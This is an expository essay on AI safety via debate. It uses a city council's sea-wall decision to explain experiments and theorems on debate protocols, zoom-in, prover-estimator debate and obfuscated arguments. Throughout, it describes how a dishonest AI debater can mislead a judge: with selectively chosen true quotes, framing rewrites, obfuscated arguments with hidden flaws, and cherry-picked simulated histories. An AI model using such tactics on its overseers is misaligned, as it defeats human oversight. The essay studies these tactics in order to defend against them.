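Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67 percent of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, a mistake that better debaters should make less often. But in 26 percent the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, and in 14 percent it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. A debate could have more than one of these faults. Better searching would not help much in the last two groups, which are the experiments' closest match to questions with no checkable answer, such as one about 2050.

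Genuine quotes were also not enough without an opponent. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters together, yet their judges were less accurate. In 52 percent of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the judge could also infer that a claim was probably sound if the opponent, who had read the same story, did not challenge it. That inference is much weaker when the opponent doesn't know the answer either, since Bob may fail to refute Alice's forecast for 2050 because nobody could.

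Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. They also cautioned that their judges had started without strong opinions, whereas city councillors voting on a sea wall usually have them.

### What a citation can certify

Suppose Alice quotes a sentence from the engineers' report. The council might want to know four things about it:

- whether the words are really in the report
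- whether they mean there what Alice takes them to mean
- whether the report is reliable
- whether the fact supports her conclusion

The quote software in the story experiments checked only the wording. A quoted sentence about a cheaper wall could be genuine and still come from a paragraph in which the engineers explain why they rejected that wall. Someone has to read the paragraph to find this out. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues had to give a web address with their evidence, so someone could at least read it in context.

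The table shows how far a citation can go for a question about a story and for three parts of the sea wall dispute.

| What the judge wants to know | Event in a story | Sea level in 2050 | Damage prevented by 2100 | Duties to future residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the words in the source? | Software can check | Software can check | Software can check | Software can check |
| Do they mean what the debater takes them to mean? | The passage shows it | The passage shows it | The passage shows it | The passage usually shows it |
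| Is the source reliable? | Not in doubt | Partly known, from earlier forecasts | Hardly known, since nobody observes the damage under the other choice | No agreed test |
| Does the fact support the conclusion? | Usually a short step | Only with an assumption about how the past will continue | Only with a comparison to a history that never happens | Only with a value judgment |

If Alice quotes a climate agency that projects a rise of 24 centimeters, software can confirm that she quoted the number correctly. But the council still has to decide whether to believe the projection, as it does with McKinsey's estimate for quantum computers. A good record on ten-year forecasts would be a reason to believe it, though a weaker one because this forecast runs more than twice as long.

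Value claims can have citable parts too. A survey can establish that 70 percent of residents would accept a higher tax, and a city charter may contain a legal duty to protect future inhabitants. If the council has already agreed to follow the charter, quoting it could settle much of the debate, though not whether the charter is fair to the people who pay.

Where software can't do the checking, a judge can check a random sample. Under the model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, which random sampling provides. If Alice cites 20 documents and has misrepresented one of them, a councillor who carefully reads five chosen at random has a one in four chance of catching her. Nobody can calculate a similar chance for a check on a claim about how the sea will change by 2050. The model also excludes statements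 without a definite truth value, which would rule out many claims about what taxpayers owe.

### The sentence that decides the sea wall dispute

Alice and Bob now debate the sea-level forecast. Alice argues that the sea at the harbor will rise by at least 20 centimeters between 2026 and 2050, and Bob argues that it will rise by less. The table lists what each tells the council. As before, all the figures are invented.

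| Sentence | Speaker | Can a citation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sea at the harbor rose 5 centimeters from 2006 to 2016. | Alice | Yes, from the tide gauge |
| It rose 7 centimeters from 2016 to 2026. | Alice | Yes, from the tide gauge |
| The rise also sped up in the 1940s, then slowed again within ten years. | Bob | Yes, from the tide gauge |
| A climate agency projects 24 centimeters by 2050. | Alice | Yes, but only that the agency projects it |
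| The same agency's projection for 2020 was too high. | Bob | Yes, from the old projection and the gauge |
| The rise will keep speeding up. | Alice | No |
| This speed-up will fade as the last one did. | Bob | No |

The forecast depends on the two sentences that no citation can settle. If the sea keeps rising at 7 centimeters per decade, it will be about 17 centimeters higher by 2050, and Bob will be right. Alice will be right if each decade adds 2 centimeters more than the one before, which would make the sea about 25 centimeters higher. Both calculations start from the same genuine readings.

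Alice could cite a physicist who explains why melting ice should make the rise accelerate. This could help the council learn that what happened in the 1940s had a different cause. But the physicist's explanation supports a forecast only if the same processes dominate at this harbor for the next 24 years, and Bob can cite other sources to dispute that.

### True facts that mislead

A debater who cannot invent or misquote facts can still mislead the council by choosing which ones to present. One debater can make the rise seem to be accelerating by citing only the past 20 years, while the other can make the alarm seem familiar and overdone by citing only the 1940s and the failed projection.

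*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents an AI system for American-style policy debate that takes its evidence from a fixed collection. Its developers try to make sure that each summary matches its source, but concede that selective citation can still produce "factually referenced but misleading" claims. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that true fragments of evidence alone can lead AI models to a false belief.

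*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human judges are also vulnerable to framing. In its experiment, two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. Both had the whole story and instructions not to invent facts. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, making them longer or including logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

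The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which techniques worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may be less manipulative. The longer arguments included an extra reason, so the difference was not purely one of style. Still, the better-presented side gained votes even though the facts of the case had not changed and its opponent had a chance to reply.

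Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Those participants may simply have been more careful, so it is unclear whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help. It would help less with the sea wall than with a detective story, where a piece of physical evidence may point to one suspect, because Alice and Bob both rely on the physical evidence of the tide gauge readings.

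Misleading selection can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true claims may be enough to win a debate, so a debater can choose one that also serves another purpose. In their hypothetical example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up a view about the cause of the damage, which was not being debated.

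In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, each hint can be too small to affect who wins, but the hints add up over a long debate. They propose letting the opponent object to a consistent slant across several rounds. The judge would then test the alleged slant against independent human judgments or other outside feedback. This remedy needs a neutral reference point, and for a question such as how much the 1940s should count, people may not agree on what an unslanted presentation looks like.

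### Can the opponent supply what is missing?

Debate already has a remedy for selective evidence, since Bob can mention the 1940s if Alice leaves them out. This explains much of debate's advantage over consultancy in the story experiments. Economists have studied when this remedy works, using models in which interested parties can hide facts but cannot fake them.

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties is generally not enough to bring out the truth if the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can be if the parties' interests are opposed in the right way. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate between a right and a wrong answer about a story meets this condition, because the honest debater gains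 from the truth.

In the sea wall debate, there may be relevant evidence that neither debater wants to cite. Suppose the engineers' report also finds that the harbor district is sinking so fast that neither a wall nor repairs will keep it dry for long. This weakens both Alice's case and Bob's. A third debater who wanted to move residents inland would cite the finding, but with only two debaters and two options, the council may never hear of it.

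The opponent also needs enough room to reply. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled a debate in which both sides know every fact and can reveal only true ones. If each debater has time to reveal all the facts the answer depends on, the debate reaches the true answer, because the honest debater can reveal them all alone. If each has time for all but one of those facts, the result can be as wrong as possible.

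On some questions, the side with less to prove has an advantage. To show that an existing flood barrier is sound, Alice might have to present inspections of all ten sections, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. He can also use up her turns by citing a real crack that workers have since repaired, waiting for her to explain the repair, and then citing another. A strict word limit makes this worse, although long arguments also carry risks, as the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed.

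Adding debaters does not always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosing facts is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to do so, and an additional party can therefore leave the person deciding worse off. Accusations of hiding evidence carry risks too. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modeled courts in which one side may question the other to suggest that it has withheld something, and found that without safeguards this made verdicts worse.

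Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate without an answer key by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the outcome much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The detective experiment would have failed this test. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Passing the test would prove little, however, because a firmly prejudiced judge would also give the same verdict in either order.

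Suppose that none of these problems arises. Alice and Bob know every relevant document and have unlimited time, and for every fact, at least one of them wants to reveal it. In Kovařík and Carey's model this would settle the question, because the answer depends only on facts that the debaters can reveal. But the sea level in 2050 depends partly on things that have not happened yet. The most an opponent can do is make sure the council knows everything that anyone could cite in 2026, and the council would still have to judge whether the rise will keep speeding up.

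### What citations leave to argue about

Citations are still worth requiring on questions like these because they make it much harder to invent facts. Quote-checking software would have immediately exposed the quotations the critic made up in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

Citations also shorten the list of things in dispute. Before anyone checks the citations, Alice and Bob might disagree about how fast the sea has been rising, whether it ever sped up before, and what the climate agency projected. Afterward they disagree only about whether a faster rise in the past decade implies a faster rise in the next, and how much a single episode in the 1940s should count against 20 years of recent readings. Weighing dozens of such facts together is harder still. With the facts settled, the council can ask Alice why the recent speed-up should last when the one in the 1940s did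 not.

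## Narrowing a dispute to one claim the judge can decide

After Alice and Bob have settled what they can with citations, they still disagree about whether the sea will keep rising faster. They can narrow the disagreement with a procedure called zoom-in. One debater breaks a claim into parts, the other picks a part to attack, and they repeat this until they reach an end claim small enough for the judge to decide. This can reduce an enormous calculation to a single line, but it helps only if the judge can tell whether that line is right.

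### Finding one false prime

Irving and colleagues explain zoom-in with a debate about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test all 1,024.

Alice has to say how many of her primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 are in the lower half and 76 are in the upper half, and the judge checks that these add up to 173. Because the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, which actually contains 75 primes. Alice then has to divide that half, and they continue in the same way.

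| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 5 | 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and Bob wins. If Alice had started with the true total, Bob would have had no false half to point out. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty halvings.

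*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two systems narrow the dispute to one step of that function, then to a software library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

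### What zoom-in can reach in theory

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes up to a given number. The computer needs to store only the current number and a running total, but each extra binary digit in the given number doubles how many numbers it has to check. Another example is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

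The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that reading about 20 bits is enough to decide a question a million bits long. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The researchers leave open how much the judge would have to do if some steps called for human value judgments.

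Irving and colleagues present their theorem as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which part is false. Zoom-in also makes three assumptions about the claim itself:

- The claim splits into parts.
- The parts determine the whole, so a false claim must have a false part.
- The judge can decide the end claim.

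A judge does not always have to understand the subject to decide the claim a debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that ends with one logical step. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what the technical terms mean, although Irving and colleagues were unsure how reliably people could do this.

### Holding human debaters to one point

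In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (*Writeup*). They wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from their weak points.

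The team then made zoom-in part of the rules. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. But a dishonest debater could now reinterpret a vague claim whenever it was attacked. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adjust the claim's meaning to fit.

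Cross-examination would help in the sea wall debate. If Alice says sea level rise will "speed up," Bob can ask a copy of her whether she means in every decade or only on average. She then has to commit to one meaning before she knows which one he will attack.

Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles with one clearly right answer that debaters could explain. A question about a Slinky toy caused trouble because videos showed what it does, but nobody on the team could easily explain why. The researchers did not expect debate to work when a debater has observations but no explanation. An experienced forecaster may be in a similar position, with a good track record but no chain of reasons that an opponent could challenge.

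### Where the sea wall dispute ends up

Alice expects the sea to rise 25 centimeters by 2050, and Bob expects 17. Alice breaks her figure into 9 centimeters in the first decade, 11 in the second and 5 in the last four years. Bob breaks his into 7, 7 and 3. The parts add up to the totals, so Bob can dispute the first decade, and the debaters can keep dividing it until they are arguing about a single year. But a claim about the sea level in 2031 is still a forecast, which the council cannot check in 2026.

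They could instead split the argument into its reasons. Alice says that melting ice caused the recent speed-up and that the melting will keep getting faster. Bob accepts the cause but disputes the prediction. After several more rounds, they may narrow the dispute to whether the melting will still be getting faster in 2036. The council would then know exactly where Alice and Bob disagree, but it would have no check as simple as dividing 1,001 by 7 to decide who is right.

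The table shows where a zoom-in might stop for each kind of uncheckable question.

| Kind of question | Possible end claim | What the council lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes too late | The melting will still be getting faster in 2036 | Measurements from 2036 |
| Distant or counterfactual consequence | Without the wall, a storm in 2071 would have flooded the market square | Any way to observe what would have happened without the wall |
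| Value | A dollar of flood damage in 2100 matters as much as a dollar of tax today | A standard that both sides accept |
| Fuzzy expert judgment | The other harbor is similar enough for its flood study to apply here | Clear criteria for "similar enough" |

Value questions may also violate the assumption that the parts determine the whole. Two councillors can agree about every consideration for and against the wall and still disagree about which side outweighs the other. Bob would then have no false part to name, even if he were sure that Alice's conclusion was wrong.

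Narrowing the dispute still helps the council, which can now take the claim about melting to someone who studies ice. That is a better use of an expert than asking whether to build a wall. The council can also find out which measurements over the next few years would favor Alice or Bob. But if it has to vote this year, it must decide the claim about melting by judgment.

### Counting the human answer as correct

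Theorists have dealt with questions that have no checkable answer by treating the human judgment as the right answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. Their model contains no separate truth that could show the oracle to be wrong. Their example is drafting a contract, where "correctness is defined by human judgement." This is reasonable for a contract, since its meaning may depend on how a court reads it.

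Another example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. She excludes one and predicts that three quarters of human raters would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who say it has a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. The debaters are arguing about what the raters would say, which the experimenters can check immediately, even if nobody can establish whether the study is flawed.

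This gives every end claim an answer, including claims about fairness or about 2036. It also makes it possible to prove that if people with enough time could check a complete argument, they can reach the same verdict by judging a fixed number of its steps, however long the argument is, while two AI systems compete. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the debaters' and the judge's work.

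When the raters disagree among themselves, the theorem also requires that small changes in their answers have only a limited effect on the result. Even then, the number of human answers needed may be very large, though fixed. If a change of one percentage point in the raters' answers can shift the result by at most one point, settling one disputed step with the published protocol's constants would still take roughly 20 million human answers. This is because the share of raters who give a particular answer has to match Alice's prediction to within about a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version would have to allow a much rougher match.

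The theorem also assumes that debaters can write out the whole argument in a form people could check and can predict human judgments accurately. For uncheckable questions, the most important assumption is that the human answers are reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

If 60 percent of raters believe that the melting will still be getting faster in 2036, Alice can win by predicting 60 percent. The council would then have an accurate measurement of the raters' opinion, which may be a poor guide to how fast the ice will actually melt.

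Debate is meant to be a shortcut to the result that a much longer process of human checking would produce. Irving warns that if the people in that process are systematically biased, the result may be unsafe even when debate reproduces it perfectly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement.

Occasional mistakes by the judge can matter too. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that learn from a judge's verdicts over many rounds. They constructed problems in which each wrong verdict leads to many wrong answers, with no upper limit on the number. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, by contrast, the error rate can settle near the rate of wrong labels. The constructed problems are worst cases, so wrong verdicts may do less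 damage in real training. But a judge who regularly decides claims that nobody can check will probably give more wrong verdicts than one who tests whether numbers are prime.

Defining correctness by human judgment is more natural for values than for forecasts. Many people think fairness depends at least partly on what people would endorse after reflection, though someone still has to decide whose judgment counts.

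### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob can name the false half because he can count the primes in it. But real debaters often cannot tell which part of an argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal error, and the honest debater may know the error exists but be unable to find it.

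Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true claim, and Alice wins.

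Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion. Alice picks a statement that has an even chance of being true. She claims that it is true, and that if it is true, her conclusion follows. Exactly one of these claims is false, because in formal logic an "if" claim counts as true whenever its first half is false. Bob can't tell which one without knowing whether the statement is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and checking one at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

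Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could build less artificial arguments of this kind for all the physics puzzles they were studying. The judge sees a complicated argument in which every step anyone checks is fine, while Bob insists there is a mistake somewhere. An honest argument about a difficult subject can look exactly the same, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about it.

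The problem is harder to notice on uncheckable questions. Suppose Alice's estimate of $2 billion in flood damage rests on 400 assumptions about storms, house prices and population. Bob may have good reason to think the total is much too high, perhaps because similar estimates have been too high before, without knowing which assumptions are wrong. If the debate were about a physics puzzle, the experimenters could look up the answer and see that the wrong side had won. But nobody will ever observe the damage that the wall prevented, so a mistaken verdict for Alice might never be discovered.

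### Making hidden flaws count against the argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out every step, so that Bob can check them all. But this rules out arguments too long to write down, where zoom-in would be most useful.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and a human judge decides the last one. Alice is rewarded in proportion to the size of each error she finds, but only if she gets the direction right.

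Suppose one of 100 parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each part a 99 percent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Alice loses under these rules, although the older ones let her win if nobody could find the flaw.

The disadvantage is that Bob can attack sound arguments in the same way, by expressing a little doubt about every part. Alice can win only with an argument that tolerates small doubts, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability and measure with a number, ρ (rho). If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

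For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so it can be certain that one step is wrong even if each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

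An unstable argument loses even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish good unstable arguments from bad ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. They also argue that people should distrust an argument that combines many rough judgments and depends on each one being exactly right.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still go wrong on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to build him, because its construction uses the true answers. The bound on Bob's effort grows about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time. Three later coauthors found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

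Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the method in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Researchers made an early attempt to train language models under these rules, on long reading problems with known answers, but it failed. They blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way such models learn, and did not think larger models alone would fix it.

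In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proposed simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be chosen, and the debate continues on that part until a human judge decides the final claim.

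Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when most do not. She must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules let him object to the second argument without checking any papers.

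Bob no longer needs to know where the flaw is, but he may miss it in a single debate. If ρ is 4 and the debate narrows three times, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise that minimum to 95 percent. By comparison, if there were 99 papers or smaller claims at every step, checking everything would mean deciding nearly a million final claims.

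These rules work on every question of the right kind, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if they use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Researchers would have to know something about how human judgment works internally to improve on them. A similar kind of robustness may make the opponent unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols with a single AI system, some of which work when the result would still hold if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong.

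Stability would help the council with Alice's damage estimate, because if all 400 assumptions have to be right, Bob can object to the argument without finding the bad ones. It would not help with her sea-level forecast, which depends mainly on whether the melting keeps getting faster. An argument that depends on a single claim has a ρ of only 1, because any flaw must be in that claim. Alice's forecast therefore passes the stability test easily, and the debate goes straight to a claim that the council cannot check.

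### Arguing that nobody can tell

A debate may narrow to a claim that nobody can settle. A debater can say so and win, but has to defend that position.

Irving and colleagues use a board game to show how a debater might narrow a dispute to one claim the judge can decide. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating who would win from a certain position with perfect play, and the rules allow them 100 moves. Alice says that the game would take more than 100 moves to settle. They test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within the limit, he has refuted her. If the game is still going after 100 moves and both have played well, she has shown that the limit is too low.

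Alice cannot win just by pointing out that some games last longer than the limit. In Go, people have constructed artificial games of more than 10^47 moves, but professional games very rarely last more than 400. Irving and colleagues draw two small trees of possible moves. The claim of ignorance fails in the first tree because, although one line of play continues past the limit, a player can prove the point by taking a shorter line. The claim succeeds in the second because the only way to avoid the long line is a move that gives up the point.

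The same distinction applies to the sea wall. Bob may argue that the council should not decide because nobody knows how high the sea will be in 2050. Alice can agree that nobody knows and still defeat the objection by showing that the harbor's present defenses will fail after a rise of 15 centimeters, since the forecast rises of 17 and 25 centimeters are both above that. If the defenses fail at 20 centimeters, whether they fail by 2050 depends on how far the sea rises, and Bob's objection stands.

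A debater can claim ignorance about values too. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. If a debater claimed that the interests of present and future residents can't be compared, the council could treat the claim the same way, but the result would depend on what the councillors regard as comparable.

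The game has a move counter that shows whether the claim of ignorance was justified. The council has no such check on a claim about the melting in 2036, because more debate cannot supply measurements from the future. It has to judge whether the question can be answered, and a debater with a weak case has a reason to make it look unanswerable. Bob could list every failed climate projection he can find, even if recent projections have been accurate.

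Concluding that the answer is unknown may also favor one side. If the council decides that nobody can forecast the sea level, it may put off the decision, which is what Bob wanted. The council could guard against this by ruling that such a conclusion settles only the forecast. Bob would then still have to argue that waiting is better when the sea level is unknown.

Complete ignorance is also rare. Alice and Bob may both think a rise of at least 15 centimeters is more likely than not, but Alice puts the chance at 90 percent and Bob at 60. A judge who can answer only "yes," "no" or "nobody can tell" cannot record what they agree on or how far apart they are.

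## Disputes about chance and about many weak pieces of evidence

Zoom-in finds the false part of a false claim, but a forecast can mislead even when no single part of it is false. Alice can describe a future in which each event is plausible but the whole sequence is very unlikely. She can also report each of ten studies correctly and still overstate what they show together. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify a false part of her argument.

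### Twenty storms in twenty years

Irving and colleagues ran into the problem of chance when working out how debaters could argue about a simulation. Suppose a computer model simulates the harbor over the next 20 years. If the model has no random steps, zoom-in works as it does for counting primes. The debaters keep halving the period until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run.

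Now add storms. Say that each year has a 30 percent chance of a damaging storm, whatever happened in other years (the figures are again invented). Alice wants the wall built now, so she presents a simulated future with a damaging storm in every one of the 20 years. Bob can question any year he likes, but a storm in that year is an ordinary event, and the judge has no reason to reject it. Yet the chance of all 20 is

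0.3^20 ≈ 0.000000000035

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. On average, a 20-year period would have six such years.

Bob can't win just by saying that Alice's exact history is improbable, because every exact history is. Even the most likely one, with no storms at all, has a chance below 1 in 1,000. A history with storms in six particular years has a chance of about 5 in a million. Six storm years are unremarkable only because there are 38,760 ways to spread them over the period, which together have a 19 percent chance, while there is only one way to have 20 storm years. Bob therefore has to argue about the total number of storms, which no single step of the simulation contains.

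One of several remedies Irving and colleagues considered is to fix the random steps in advance. Computers produce random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the question specifies the seed, every step has one correct outcome and zoom-in works again. But they doubted that AI systems could learn to play this version, because the debaters would have to know what outcomes that particular seed produces. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny early difference can lead to very different outcomes.

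Bob could also point to an overall statistic that looks wrong. This is easy if Alice describes a future with 20 storms, but she can be more careful. She could choose 12 storm years, since the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 200, which is suspicious but not absurd. Or she could keep the number at six and have every storm arrive at the highest tide of the month, in which case Bob would have to notice the tides. Irving and colleagues did not believe that every misleading history contains such a telltale statistic.

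Or Bob could answer with a history in which four storms come and the repaired defenses hold. If both histories are plausible and favor different decisions, the council learns that one simulated history can't settle the matter. But Bob can do this even when Alice's history is typical, by finding a rarer one that still looks plausible, and the council might then throw out good evidence.

The debaters could argue about the average of many histories instead of a single history. With a million histories, they would need about 20 halvings to get down to one. At each stage they would have to know the average for the group in dispute and describe that group in a way the judge understands. Irving and colleagues left the problem of chance open in 2018.

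### Taking the choice of luck away from the debaters

In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way to stop Alice from choosing the random events. At each random step she states only a probability, such as 30 percent for a storm. A copy of each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The result is the fractional part of their sum, and a storm happens if it is 0.3 or less. For example, 0.62 and 0.85 add up to 1.47, which leaves 0.47, so that year has no storm. The result is random as long as one copy picks its number at random, whatever the other copy does.

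Alice can now cheat only by misstating a probability. If Bob objects, the judge checks that one probability against repeated samples, as with the raters in the caffeine review.

This deals with the 20 storms, but small misstatements can still add up. Suppose the old defenses have a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, and so a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If a debater puts the yearly risk at 4 percent, the chance of lasting 20 years rises to 44 percent. A one-point error in the yearly risk moves the result by eight points, so the judge has to measure each disputed probability quite precisely. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to such errors, so if the sensitivity doubles, the judge needs four times as many samples.

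It is also hard to tell from a single run whether a chance is 60 or 90 percent, which may be what Alice and Bob disagree about. The theorem applies directly only if a run gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. For closer questions, the debaters have to combine many runs.

The larger difficulty is that the judge can rerun a computer model but cannot draw repeated samples of the storms of 2041. The council could count past storms, but that helps only if the future resembles the past, which Alice disputes. It could also ask people how likely a storm is, but as with the melting, that would measure only their opinion.

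### Adding up evidence that stands on its own

Many conclusions rest on a large body of evidence in which no single item is decisive. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it seems badly suited to them. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. The debate then narrows to the challenged part.

Suppose the council wants to know whether the melting will keep speeding up until 2050. It starts with odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Alice has ten studies, and the result of each is twice as likely if the melting will keep speeding up as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each study on its own doubles the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds double ten times:

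(1 to 10) × 2^10 = 1,024 to 10, or about 99 percent.

Independent here means that someone who already knew how the melting would go could learn nothing about one study's result from another's.

Bob can check this summary piece by piece. If Alice says that the studies multiply the odds by 1,024 and the true figure is 512, she must have overstated at least one study, and Bob can challenge her on it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Irving and colleagues consider the procedure perfectly sound for simple operations like addition.

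Kovařík and Carey showed that debate works well in general when the evidence is independent. Each debater does best by presenting the strongest items on their side, and it makes no difference who speaks first. The judge goes wrong only because of evidence that nobody had time to present, but that error can be large. Suppose Bob has three studies that each halve the odds, and each debater may present only three items. After both have presented three studies, the council is back at 9 percent, although all 13 studies together would bring it to 93 percent. Alice can avoid this with a summary, because she can count all ten of her studies and defend only the one that Bob disputes.

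### Ten studies, or one study ten times

Suppose that all ten studies apply the same method to the same measurements of the same ice sheet. The first study doubles the odds and the other nine don't change them, so the odds are 2 to 10 and the probability is only 17 percent.

All ten studies on Alice's list exist, she quotes them accurately, and any one of them would double the odds if the council had seen no other. Her mistake was to multiply the ten doublings together. Bob can't expose that mistake by challenging a single study, because there is nothing wrong with any of them.

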